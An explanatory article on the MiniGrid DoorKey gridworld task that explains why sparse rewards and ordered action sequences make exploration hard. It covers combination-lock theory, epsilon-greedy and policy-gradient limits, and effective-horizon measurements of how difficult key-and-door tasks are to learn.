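# The Door-and-Key Problem: Sparse Reward and Ordered Action Sequences in Gridworld Exploration

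## What is the door-and-key task?

The door-and-key task is a small test problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program moves a marker around a grid. It has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square on the far side, and it receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. The task is trivial for people, who already know what keys are for, but hard for a program that starts with no knowledge, because random actions seldom lead to the goal.

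Much of the experimental work on the problem uses DoorKey, an implementation from MiniGrid, a free library of grid worlds. According to *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023), the library began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, where its developers wanted something simple enough for graduate students to understand and modify.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning problem has two parts, an agent (the learning program) and an environment (here, the grid). At each time step, the environment is in some *state*. In DoorKey, the state consists of the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is locked. The agent chooses an *action*, the state changes in response, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to success or the time limit.

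The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. It usually assigns a probability to each action in a given state, such as 0.6 for going forward and 0.2 for turning left. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

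To do that, the agent needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. An agent that always repeats the best thing it has found will never find anything better, and it has no starting point if it hasn't found anything yet.

Many algorithms work through *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, give the standard definition, which written out term by term is

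Q(state, action) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it, with the agent keeping to its policy throughout. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, because it can simply take the action with the highest number.

Work on DoorKey often uses two standard algorithms. One is Deep Q-Network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. It stores past steps in a memory, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Through these updates, the step just before the goal gains a high value first, then the step before that, and eventually the first move of the episode. DQN explores crudely, taking a random action with a small probability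 that usually shrinks during training, and otherwise taking the action with the highest Q-value.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, while a second network predicts the return from each state. PPO then raises or lowers the probability of each action depending on whether it led to more or less return than predicted. It limits how much each batch can change the policy, then discards the batch and collects a new one. PPO explores only because its policy is partly random.

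DQN and PPO get no learning signal from the rewards while every reward is zero. DQN's targets then contain no information about the goal, and none of PPO's episodes has a higher return than any other.

### The rules of DoorKey

A wall with one locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and the key start in the left room, and the goal square is in the right one. The agent occupies one tile, faces one of four directions, and can act only on the tile directly in front of it. Each tile holds at most one object. *BabyAI* (2018) gives the general MiniGrid rule that the agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway (the goal square is an exception). The agent therefore has to stop beside the key, face it, and pick it up, rather than collect it by walking over it.

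MiniGrid gives every agent the same seven actions. *Door Key*, the official rules from the non-profit Farama Foundation, which now maintains MiniGrid, lists two of them as unused.

| Number | Action | Effect in DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | turns the agent a quarter-turn left on the spot |
| 1 | right | turns the agent a quarter-turn right on the spot |
| 2 | forward | moves the agent one tile ahead, if nothing blocks it |
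| 3 | pickup | takes the key, if the key is directly ahead |
| 4 | drop | puts the key down again (marked "unused") |
| 5 | toggle | unlocks and opens the door, if the door is directly ahead and the agent holds the key |
| 6 | done | nothing (marked "unused") |

The label "unused" is not always accurate. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, which gives the rules for a harder related task, also applies it to toggle, although an agent must open doors to finish that task. For drop, the label seems to mean that no solution needs the action. Drop still works, since Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe the seven actions as consistent across all environments, and an agent that puts the key down undoes its progress.

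The agent sees only a 7×7 square of tiles, most of them ahead of it. Three numbers per tile give the object's type, its colour and, for doors, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent also receives the direction it faces and a mission sentence, which never changes in DoorKey. Walls and closed doors block the view, so the goal stays out of sight until the agent opens the door.

The agent, the key, the dividing wall and the door change position from episode to episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, say the goal moves too, but the library's standard code keeps it in the bottom-right corner. According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), the wall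 can be anywhere from the third column to the third from last, counting the outer wall as the first column. The two rooms are therefore very unequal in size in some episodes.

DoorKey comes in four registered sizes. The named size includes the outer wall, so the 8×8 version has a 6×6 area inside. The default time limit is ten steps per tile of the full grid.

| Version | Area inside the outer wall | Width of the left room | Default time limit |
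|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3×3 | 1 | 250 steps |
| 6×6 | 4×4 | 1 to 2 | 360 steps |
| 8×8 | 6×6 | 1 to 4 | 640 steps |
| 16×16 | 14×14 | 1 to 12 | 2,560 steps |

### What the agent earns

An agent that reaches the goal receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

and an agent that runs out of time receives 0. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, works this out for two routes through the same 8×8 grid. The direct route takes 18 of the 640 permitted steps and earns 1 − 0.9 × 18/640 = 0.9747. A more roundabout one takes 28 steps and earns 0.9606. Ten wasted steps therefore cost about 0.014, and an agent that blunders onto the goal on the very last permitted step still gets 0.1. The formula does favour speed, but only mildly. What it mostly separates is arriving from not arriving.

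The agent earns no reward for taking the key or opening the door. *Door Key* only implies this through its reward formula, but *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states it explicitly for a simplified key-and-door grid with the same kind of reward. An agent that collects the key, unlocks the door and is one tile from the goal when time runs out gets a return of zero, the same as an agent that spins in place for all 640 steps. A learning algorithm that uses only returns therefore treats the two episodes as equally bad.

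Once an agent knows the way, the differences in value between its actions are small too. On the 18-step route with a discount of γ = 0.99, the reward arrives 17 steps after the first action, so that action has a Q-value of 0.99^17 × 0.9747, or about 0.822. If the agent wastes its first step on "done" and then plays perfectly, the Q-value of that step is about 0.812. To play well, a learner has to detect differences of about 0.01, and before its first success it has no reward to learn them from.

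Under this formula, the reward depends on the number of steps taken, which the grid doesn't show, so the same move in the same state can earn different rewards. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces the formula for this reason. Its agents lose 1 point on every step and gain points equal to the maximum number of steps when they reach the goal. Although these agents receive a reward at every step, the penalty is the same for every step short of the goal, so it still doesn't signal that the key matters.

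Researchers also change other rules, so results are harder to compare than the shared name suggests. Schraner shows the agent the entire grid instead of the 7×7 view. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses its own version with five actions, in which the agent cannot close an open door. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) allows 500 steps on the 16×16 grid, about a fifth of the default. The task is easier for an agent with fewer useless actions, a wider view or more time, so a claim that an agent "solved DoorKey" is hard to interpret without these details.

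### One episode, move by move

The smallest version shows best where the order of actions matters. In DoorKey 5×5 the wall always falls in the middle column, so each room is a strip one tile wide and three tiles tall. Suppose the agent starts at the top of the left strip, facing down, with the key at the bottom of the strip and the door beside the middle tile. The goal is at the bottom of the right strip. Eight actions solve it:

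1. Forward, to the middle tile. The key is now directly ahead.
2. Pickup. The agent holds the key.
3. Left. The agent now faces the door.
4. Toggle. The door unlocks and opens.
5. Forward, into the doorway.
6. Forward, into the right-hand room.
7. Right, to face down again.
8. Forward, onto the goal. The episode ends with a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 8/250 = 0.9712.

Swapping only the second and fourth actions makes the sequence fail. The agent steps forward and toggles the key, which does nothing. It turns left and tries to pick up the door, which also does nothing. The next two forward moves fail because the door is still locked. It then turns right and tries to move forward, but the key blocks it. After all eight actions, the agent is on the middle tile facing the key, as it was after its first move.

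The defining mistake in this task is toggling the locked door without the key. Even when the agent is in the right place and facing the door, the action has no effect, and the agent gets no signal that it was nearly right. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* notes that pickup has an effect only in the few states where the agent faces the key, and that opening the door works in only one state, where the agent holds the key and faces the door.

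However, no wrong action ends the episode. An agent that toggles the door before it has the key can still go back for the key, and loses only time.

Larger grids require the same sequence of actions but more walking. Good solutions on the 8×8 version take roughly 17 to 26 steps. Schraner's direct route takes 18. Ma and colleagues tested Jev, a ready-made decision model that chose actions from a text description of the scene, and measured an average of 25.6 steps, or 17.2 when the description included hints about routes and distances.

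### Harder relatives, and an Atari game

MiniGrid has several tasks built from the same parts. In KeyCorridor, the agent must pick up a ball behind a locked door, and it has to open other doors to find the room with the key. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) notes that the agent can carry only one object, so after unlocking the door it has to drop the key before it can take the ball. LockedRoom spreads the search over six rooms, and its mission sentence names the colours of the key's room and the locked door. The Farama Foundation's *Locked Room* calls this task "extremely difficult" for plain reinforcement learning.

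ObstructedMaze is more complex still. Its doors can be locked, its keys can be inside boxes that the agent must open first, and in the hardest versions balls block the doorways. *RIDE* (2020) uses a version with a 3×3 grid of rooms and a limit of 576 steps.

Outside MiniGrid, the closest equivalent is KeyRoom in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a room and reach the staircase inside to earn a reward of +1. MiniHack's *KeyRoom* lists outer rooms of 5×5 and 15×15, plus dark versions in which the agent can see the key only when standing next to it.

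The pattern became famous through an older game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was released in 1984 and later became a standard test on the Atari 2600. The game opens in a room with two locked doors. The player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, then make the whole trip back to a door. In 2015, DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional game tester's score on more than half of 49 Atari games, but it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

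Unlike DoorKey, the game rewards intermediate steps, giving 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door. But falling or touching the skull loses a life, so an agent that explores at random usually dies long before it reaches the key.

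## Why does random action rarely reach the reward?

Most mistakes in *Montezuma's Revenge* lose the player a life. Theorists study a stricter version of the same problem, the *combination lock*, in which one exact sequence of actions earns the reward and any wrong action forfeits it. DoorKey is much milder, because an agent can recover from nearly every mistake. It still makes sense to start with the lock, because it isolates the difficulty of having to get every action right in a single run.

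### The combination lock

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe a lock with two actions and a chain of states. In each state, the good action moves the agent one step along the chain and the bad action ends its chances for that episode. Only the good action in the last state earns a reward. If an agent picks uniformly among A actions, its chance of getting H steps right in a row is

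(1/A) × (1/A) × … × (1/A) = A^−H

With A = 2 actions and a lock of H = 20 steps, random action has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching the reward in an episode. With 30 steps, the chance falls to about one in a billion. With seven actions, as in MiniGrid, a lock of only seven steps is about as hard as the 20-step lock, at 1 in 823,543.

The lock is easy for an agent that can see which state it is in and remembers which actions failed there. The agent can repeat the moves that worked, then try a new action at the furthest state it has reached. The 20-step lock has 20 bad actions, so this agent fails at most 20 times and succeeds by its 21st episode. Random action takes about a million episodes because it doesn't use information from earlier failures.

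That shortcut depends on the agent seeing its own progress. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses a lock that scrambles the observations, so they reveal almost nothing about whether the last action was right. A learner that always begins at the start can then learn only from the reward, and the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the lock's key. In DoorKey, the grid does look different once the agent has picked up the key or opened the door, but before its first reward the agent has no reason to favor these changes.

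### Why ε-greedy exploration does not help

DQN's mix of random and highest-valued actions is called *ε-greedy* exploration, where ε is the probability of a random action. On a lock, this strategy does not beat pure chance, even though the agent learns as it goes.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) show in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that if all Q-values start at zero, failed episodes leave them unchanged. Every reward in a failed episode is zero, and so is every Q-value further along, so each update replaces zero with 0 + γ × 0, which is also zero. In their version, the lock takes up the first half of an H-step episode, and the agent needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes to reach the reward, where A is the number of actions.

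Before its first success, the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties between equal Q-values. If it breaks them at random, it acts uniformly at random (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). If it always takes the first action on its list, it can do far worse. Suppose that action is the bad one in every state of the 20-step lock, and ε is 0.1. The agent then takes the good action only when it acts at random and happens to pick it, which has probability 0.1/2 = 0.05. Its chance of opening the lock is 0.05^20, or about 10^−26. Liu and Brunskill (2018) argue more generally in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* that greedy actions in a lock undo the agent's progress, so ε-greedy exploration is no better than random exploration and probably worse.

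Jin and colleagues trace the lock back at least to *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* by Koenig and Simmons (1993). Earlier work had found that learning from scratch could take exponential time, but Koenig and Simmons proved that a small change to the task's representation or to the initial values avoids this.

One such change is a penalty of 1 point for every action. In *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), Q-values again start at zero, but each action's value drops below zero once the agent has tried it. The agent therefore prefers untried actions, which still have a value of zero, and it reaches the goal in at most on the order of n³ steps in a task with n states. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) makes learning tractable by changing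 the initial values instead. Jin and colleagues achieve a similar effect with a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom taken.

This is another reason why the step penalty that *Topological Experience Replay* adds to DoorKey matters. The penalty can push an agent towards actions it hasn't tried, even though it doesn't direct the agent to the key specifically. However, the n³ guarantee doesn't directly apply. It assumes that each action in each state has its own table entry and that the agent can get from any state to any other. In DoorKey, an unlocked door never locks again during the episode, so the agent can't return to states where it was locked. With a neural network instead of a table, lowering the value of an action in one state can also lower it in similar states where the agent has never tried that action.

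### When waiting times add and when they multiply

How long random exploration takes to reach the reward depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses after a mistake. An event with probability p per step takes 1/p steps on average to occur. Suppose a task has three stages, and a random agent has a 0.01 chance per step of advancing from each stage.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it waits about 100 steps for each of the three stages, or about 300 steps in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all three stages in a row. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, so the agent needs about a million attempts. Nearly all of them fail at the first step, so this is also about a million steps.

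Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *The Dependent Doors Problem*, study the case where progress persists. They consider a row of closed doors that stay open once opened. Each knock opens a door with some probability, which can depend on the other doors. Someone who can see which doors are open knocks on each until it opens, and the expected total number of knocks is the sum of the expected knocks for each door, however the doors depend on each other.

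Korman and Rodeh then remove the feedback, so the person learns nothing until every door is open, much as a DoorKey agent gets no reward until the end. With two doors that each open on half of all knocks, the second only after the first is open, the expected total is 4 knocks with feedback. Without feedback, alternating between the doors takes 6 knocks on average, and the best sequence they found by computer takes a little over 5.8. For a longer row of identical doors whose chance of opening is the same on every knock, the lack of feedback multiplies the expected number of knocks by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of doors. Korman and Rodeh's solver knows the odds in advance, which a DoorKey agent does not, but the result suggests that a missing signal between stages slows the search only modestly as long as opened doors stay open.

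A random agent can take much longer to reach the reward when wrong actions undo even a little of its progress. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a chain in which one of four actions leads a step forward and the other three lead a step back. The table compares the expected number of steps for a random agent to reach the end of this chain, a chain where wrong actions do nothing, and one where they send the agent back to the start, assuming that a wrong action in the first state leaves the agent there.

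| Length of chain | Wrong action does nothing | Wrong action costs one step | Wrong action costs all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 716 | 1,364 |
| 10 | 40 | 177,124 | about 1.4 million |
| 20 | 80 | about 10 billion | about 1.5 trillion |

The one-step penalty slows the agent so much because backward moves are three times as likely as forward ones. If the two were equally likely, the agent would complete the 20-step chain in only 420 steps on average. Random exploration would still be slow, but it becomes impractical only when backward moves are more likely than forward ones.

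### Why DoorKey is milder than a lock

On Schraner's 8×8 DoorKey grid, the direct route to the reward takes 18 steps, and a random agent has 640. It can pause, turn the wrong way and turn back, or walk around the room and still reach the reward. Its chance of success is therefore higher than its chance of producing the direct route exactly, which is 7^−18, or about 6 × 10^−16, when it picks at random among seven actions.

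The eight-step solution to the 5×5 grid shows how much this matters. The chance of playing those eight actions without a slip is 7^−8, about one in 5.8 million. At every point on the route, though, between three and five of the seven actions do nothing at all. In front of the locked door with the key in hand, for example, "forward", "pickup", "drop" and "done" all leave the grid unchanged. The agent can repeat them and lose only time, so what counts is which of the other three actions it takes first. It has a one-in-three chance there of choosing "toggle" before it turns away. Multiplying the corresponding chances for all eight steps gives

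1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/10,368

Harmless actions alone therefore improve the odds more than five hundredfold. The time limit hardly affects this figure, because a run of this kind takes 18 steps on average and the agent has 250. The true chance of success is higher, because the calculation excludes runs in which the agent takes a wrong turn and recovers.

Progress in DoorKey lasts longer at some stages than at others. Once the agent unlocks the door, it stays unlocked for the rest of the episode. A second toggle closes the door, but the agent can open it again without the key. The agent loses the key much more easily. A random agent chooses "drop" one time in seven, and the action works whenever the tile ahead is empty, so in open space the agent keeps the key for only about seven steps. Dropping the key undoes only part of the progress, because the key lands on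 the tile in front of the agent instead of returning to where it started. The agent may pick it up again on the next step, or may have moved it closer to the door.

Reaching the time limit, by contrast, erases all of the agent's progress. In the three-stage example with a chance of 0.01 per step, an agent with 640 steps completes all three stages in about 95% of episodes. With a limit of 30 steps, it succeeds in about one episode in 300, which raises the average number of steps needed to finish from about 300 to about 9,000. With a limit of three steps, the task is a combination lock, and the chance of success is one in a million. Shortening the time limit therefore moves DoorKey from near the case where waiting times add towards the case where chances multiply.

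### What the agent learns before its first success

Before its first success, a random agent gathers plenty of experience but no information about which actions are good. In Q-learning, the table's values all stay at zero, as in the lock example. DQN differs slightly because its network starts with small random outputs. These give the agent a preferred action from the beginning, but the preference is due to chance in the starting weights.

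Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, have the same problem in another form. In the simplest of them, the change to the policy is proportional to

average over episodes of (return × sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action | state))

where π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The second factor is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely, and the return determines how far to go in that direction. If every return is zero, the change is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a policy which never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however bad it is. PPO compares returns with a second network's predictions, which are rarely exactly zero at first, so its policy does move. These early movements reflect errors in the predictions and have nothing to do with the key or the door.

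More data wouldn't solve this on a lock, because even the exact gradient is tiny. Suppose the policy takes the good action with probability θ at each of H steps. Its expected return is θ^H, and raising the probability at a single step increases the return at a rate of θ^(H−1). For θ = 1/2 and H = 20, that rate is about 0.000002. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that on such a chain the gradient is exponentially small in H, and that many of the higher derivatives are too. An algorithm that follows the gradient therefore barely changes the policy. The proof applies to algorithms of this kind, and other methods can avoid the problem. Foster and Rakhlin add that existing guarantees for policy gradients require data that already cover the relevant states. Demonstrations and easier starts can supply such data.

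PPO implementations often include an *entropy bonus*, a term that favours policies which spread their probability over many actions. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

−Σ π(action | state) × ln π(action | state)

which is zero if the policy always takes the same action. For seven actions it is largest, at ln 7 ≈ 1.95, when each has a probability of 1/7. The bonus is useful before the first success because it counteracts random drift. Without it, an agent could come to turn left almost all the time and stop exploring the room.

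However, the bonus can't make the agent explore better than uniformly at random. It doesn't depend on which states the agent has visited, and entropy is already at its maximum once every action has the same probability. On a lock, the chance of reaching the reward is then A^−H again. *MADE* (2021) compared two kinds of entropy term with a term that rewards a policy for departing from regions it has already explored, using a chain that gives a reward only if the agent takes the same correct action every time. Training reached the best policy faster with the term based on explored regions than with either entropy term.

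Some algorithms add entropy to the reward, so the agent also values the entropy it will collect later. This can help on a lock where mistakes end the episode, because the agent can collect more entropy by avoiding them. With two actions and equal weight on all future entropy, the policy that maximises entropy alone completes an H-step lock with probability 1/(H + 1), or one time in 21 for H = 20. This does not help in DoorKey, where mistakes do not end the episode but reaching the goal does, so the extra reward slightly favours staying away from the goal.

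### When random exploration is provably efficient

Random exploration works well on many tasks, and theorists have identified some conditions under which it does. Liu and Brunskill consider an agent that acts at random for a fixed period, learns Q-values from that experience, and then always takes the action with the highest Q-value. They measure exploration by the *covering length*, the number of steps the agent needs to have at least an even chance of trying every action in every state. If this number grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the task's size, so does the time needed to learn a near-optimal policy.

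Their bound on the covering length depends on two properties of the random agent's movements. One is φ(s), the share of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run. If some state has a tiny share, the agent needs a very long time to reach it. The other is λ, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the agent's movements, which is small when the task has a bottleneck between two large groups of states. With S states and A actions, the covering length is at most

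8A ln(4SA) × (2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1) × Σ 1/φ(s)

where φ_min is the smallest share. Random exploration is therefore efficient if both 1/φ_min and 1/λ are polynomial.

Liu and Brunskill also give a simple test for φ. A task has *locally symmetric actions* if, for any two states, each action leading from one to the other has a counterpart leading back with the same probability. In such a task, no state has an exponentially small share. Most gridworlds with moves in the four compass directions pass this test, and so does a version of Taxi, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drops them at a destination.

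Their counterexample is a chain where one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. A competent agent crosses n steps in n moves, but a random one needs about 2^n, because it spends half as much time in each state as in the one before it. They argue that *Montezuma's Revenge* has a similar structure, since death returns the player to an earlier point. Pong has nearly symmetric actions if one ignores details such as the ball's speed. These comparisons with Atari games are informal, but they are consistent with DQN learning Pong easily and doing worse on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

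DoorKey only partly meets the test. Left and right turns undo each other, and "drop" reverses "pickup". Undoing a forward step takes five actions (two turns, a step and two more turns). Unlocking the door can't be undone, and the doorway is a bottleneck. Even where the bound applies, a polynomial number of steps can be impractically large. For a task with 100 equally visited states, seven actions and λ = 0.01, the formula gives about 9 billion steps. This is an upper limit and probably a very loose one, so the bound guarantees little about a small grid.

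Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse agents that keep learning while they explore. They ask how easily an agent's exploration can reveal a policy better than its current one. When the agent can tabulate every state, their measure, the *myopic exploration gap* α, is the largest value of

(return of the better policy − return of the current policy) / √c

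where the exploring agent must take every action in every state at least 1/c times as often as each of the two policies does. The number of episodes the agent needs grows with 1/α². For ε-greedy exploration the worst case is c = (A/ε)^H, which for the 20-step lock with ε = 0.1 is about 10^26, in line with the earlier calculation.

The better policy can be any improvement on the current one, so if a slightly better policy is easy to reach, the agent can improve in small steps, as it could in a game that awards 100 points for a key. In DoorKey, every policy that never reaches the goal has a return of zero, so the first improvement has to be a complete solution. Its return is about 0.97 on the 8×8 grid, which makes the number of episodes roughly proportional to c. If the exploring agent reaches the last step before the goal a thousandth as often as a competent one does, c is at least 1,000.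 Finding the actual figure for a given grid requires calculating a quantity such as its hitting time (the expected number of random steps to the goal) or its effective horizon (how far ahead an agent must search before random play can rank its actions).

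## What makes one key-and-door task harder than another?

The length of the shortest solution is a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) trained PPO on a 16×16 DoorKey grid and on an empty room of the same size. The shortest solution takes 29 actions in DoorKey and 27 in the empty room. PPO solved the empty room after about 178,000 steps but had not solved DoorKey after 5 million.

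Researchers calculated hitting times for chains of keys and doors in 2018 and the effective horizon for key-and-door grids in 2023. Both are better guides to a task's difficulty, and both start from what a random agent would do.

### The effective horizon

Calculating exactly how a random agent would perform requires a complete map of the task, with every state and the result of every action in it. Laidlaw and colleagues built such maps for 155 tasks and called the collection BRIDGE. It contains 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. The largest maps have tens of millions of states.

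Each MiniGrid task uses one fixed layout and is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent has 100 steps to reach the goal and receives a reward of 1 if it does, regardless of how many steps it takes.

The effective horizon comes from a deliberately simple learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). In its basic form it works like this:

1. For each possible first action, run m episodes that begin with that action and continue at random.
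2. Average the returns, and keep the action with the highest average.
3. Start again, replay the action already chosen, and select the second action in the same way. Continue until the last step of the episode.

GORP can also look further ahead. It then tests every sequence of k actions before the random part begins, and keeps only the first action of the best sequence. With A actions there are A^k sequences to test at each of the T steps in an episode. Each test takes m episodes of T steps, so the total is

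T × A^k × m × T = T²A^k m

The effective horizon H combines the depth of the search and the number of random episodes in one number:

H = k + log_A m

GORP then needs T²A^H steps in total, where A is the number of actions and H is the smallest value that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Increasing H by one multiplies the number of steps by A.

H is about as large as T for a combination lock, which gives the exponential worst case, but it is much smaller for most tasks in BRIDGE. On the 5×5 DoorKey grid, H is at most 3.6. That corresponds to k = 1 and 105 random episodes for each of six actions, so the total is 100 × 6 × 105 × 100 = 6.3 million steps.

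A search depth of one is enough for any task of this kind, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove. If the goal is still within reach after an action, a random agent has some chance of getting there, so the action has a positive Q-value under random play. If the goal is out of reach, the Q-value is zero. One lucky episode is therefore enough to show that an action is good. The remaining problem is how long GORP must wait for that episode:

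H ≤ 1 + log_A (ln(2T) / p)

Here p is the random agent's smallest chance of success after any action that leaves the goal within reach. The formula can be very pessimistic because p describes the least favourable moment in the episode, such as when time has almost run out. In an empty 5×5 room, p is about 1/729, which gives a limit of 8.5 on H. A more detailed calculation that weights each moment by how likely GORP is to reach it lowers the limit to 1.64.

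This result depends on every solution receiving the same reward of 1. MiniGrid's usual formula gives a slow solution slightly less reward than a fast one, so an action can keep the goal reachable without being optimal.

### DoorKey from 5×5 to 16×16

The table gives the calculated difficulty of four DoorKey grids and the number of steps each algorithm needed. Laidlaw and colleagues stopped PPO and DQN after 5 million steps and GORP after 100 million. For PPO and DQN, they took the median of five runs and reported the better of two settings.

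| Grid | States | H (upper limit) | T²A^H | PPO | DQN | GORP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 265 | 3.6 | 6.3 million | 70,100 | 145,000 | 817,000 |
| 6×6 | 1,300 | 5.0 | 75 million | 722,000 | 285,000 | 6.8 million |
| 8×8 | 9,240 | 6.6 | 1.3 billion | 835,000 | 723,000 | not solved |
| 16×16 | 358,000 | 14.1 | 10^15 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

In the empty rooms, H rises from 1.6 at 5×5 to 7.9 at 16×16. These values are not directly comparable with those for DoorKey, because the agent has three actions in the empty rooms and six in DoorKey. Each additional unit of H therefore multiplies the total, T²A^H, by three in the empty rooms and by six in DoorKey. Comparing the totals is fairer. DoorKey's total is about 100 times the empty room's at 5×5, 5,000 times at 8×8 and 17 million times at 16×16.

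*Montezuma's Revenge* shows why the number of actions matters. BRIDGE includes the opening of the game, cut to 15 decisions, where an agent can earn at most the 100 points for the key. H is 8.2, well below the 14.1 for the largest DoorKey grid. But the game has 18 actions, and 18^8.2 is about 2 × 10^10, within a factor of about five of 6^14.1 for the DoorKey grid. PPO, DQN and GORP all failed to get the 100 points.

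The most important limit of the DoorKey figures is that they come from a fixed layout. An agent can memorise its way through a single grid, so the 835,000 steps at 8×8 are not an estimate for standard DoorKey, where the layout changes. Random layouts require a policy that works on grids the agent has never seen, which is harder, but they could also make the first success come sooner, since some layouts place the key near the agent and the door.

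Each row also describes a single layout, so part of the difference between two rows may come from where the key and door happened to be. The shortest solutions take 11, 14, 17 and 29 actions, while the 5×5 example solved earlier took only eight.

Tasks also differ in their time limits. The 100-step limit in BRIDGE is far below the defaults of 640 at 8×8 and 2,560 at 16×16, and a short limit makes random success much rarer. PPO's failure at 16×16 therefore doesn't show that it would fail with the default limit, which would make the same grid easier to explore.

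The paper's results also conflict in places. PPO's final return on DoorKey 6×6 is listed as 0, although the step counts include that grid as solved. This may be because Laidlaw and colleagues count PPO as successful once more than half of its training episodes reach the goal, even if the policy fails when it always takes its most probable action. Small differences between step counts therefore mean little.

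These step counts all apply to random exploration. R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every untried action as if it gave the maximum reward, needs at most S × A × T steps on a deterministic task with S states. For the 16×16 DoorKey grid, that is at most 215 million steps, compared with 10^15 for GORP. An agent that keeps track of what it has tried may still need many steps, but far fewer than the value of H implies for an agent that explores randomly.

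### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

Across the BRIDGE tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between T²A^H and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rank the tasks identically. For DQN it was 0.74. The correlation between PPO's and DQN's step counts was 0.77, so the formula predicts each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count does.

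Older measures did worse. The covering length, which Even-Dar and Mansour proposed and Liu and Brunskill later used to analyse random exploration, had correlations of 0.35 with PPO and 0.27 with DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues put its upper limit at about 2 × 10^15 episodes for the 8×8 DoorKey grid, which PPO solved in under a million steps. An agent can ignore most of the places where a key could lie, so a measure that requires it to visit them all greatly exaggerates the difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the myopic exploration gap of Dann and colleagues because they had no easy way to calculate it for an arbitrary task.

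The effective horizon predicts the actual number of steps much less reliably. The typical error was a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. On DoorKey, the formula overestimates the steps PPO needs by a factor of about 90 at 5×5 and 1,600 at 8×8. At 8×8, GORP failed to solve the task within 100 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than a million.

One reason for the difference is that GORP learns each step separately. It uses a success to choose one action and then goes back to random play for the rest of the episode. PPO can make every action in a successful episode more likely, which makes the next success easier to reach. PPO and DQN can also apply what they learn in one state to similar states. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this is why GORP took over 80 million steps on a shortened version of Pong, while PPO took about 141,000. The agent has to hit the ball several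 times, and GORP must learn each hit from the beginning.

The formula was better at separating tasks that PPO could solve within 5 million steps from those it could not, with 86% accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the cutoff that worked best on the same tasks.

Unlike the covering length, the effective horizon changes when the reward changes. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with intermediate rewards for moving closer to the goal, picking up objects or opening doors. The predicted effect of these rewards on learning time had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual effect for PPO, but only 0.35 for DQN. The comparison could include only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without the extra rewards, so it excludes cases such as the 16×16 DoorKey grid, where those rewards would matter most.

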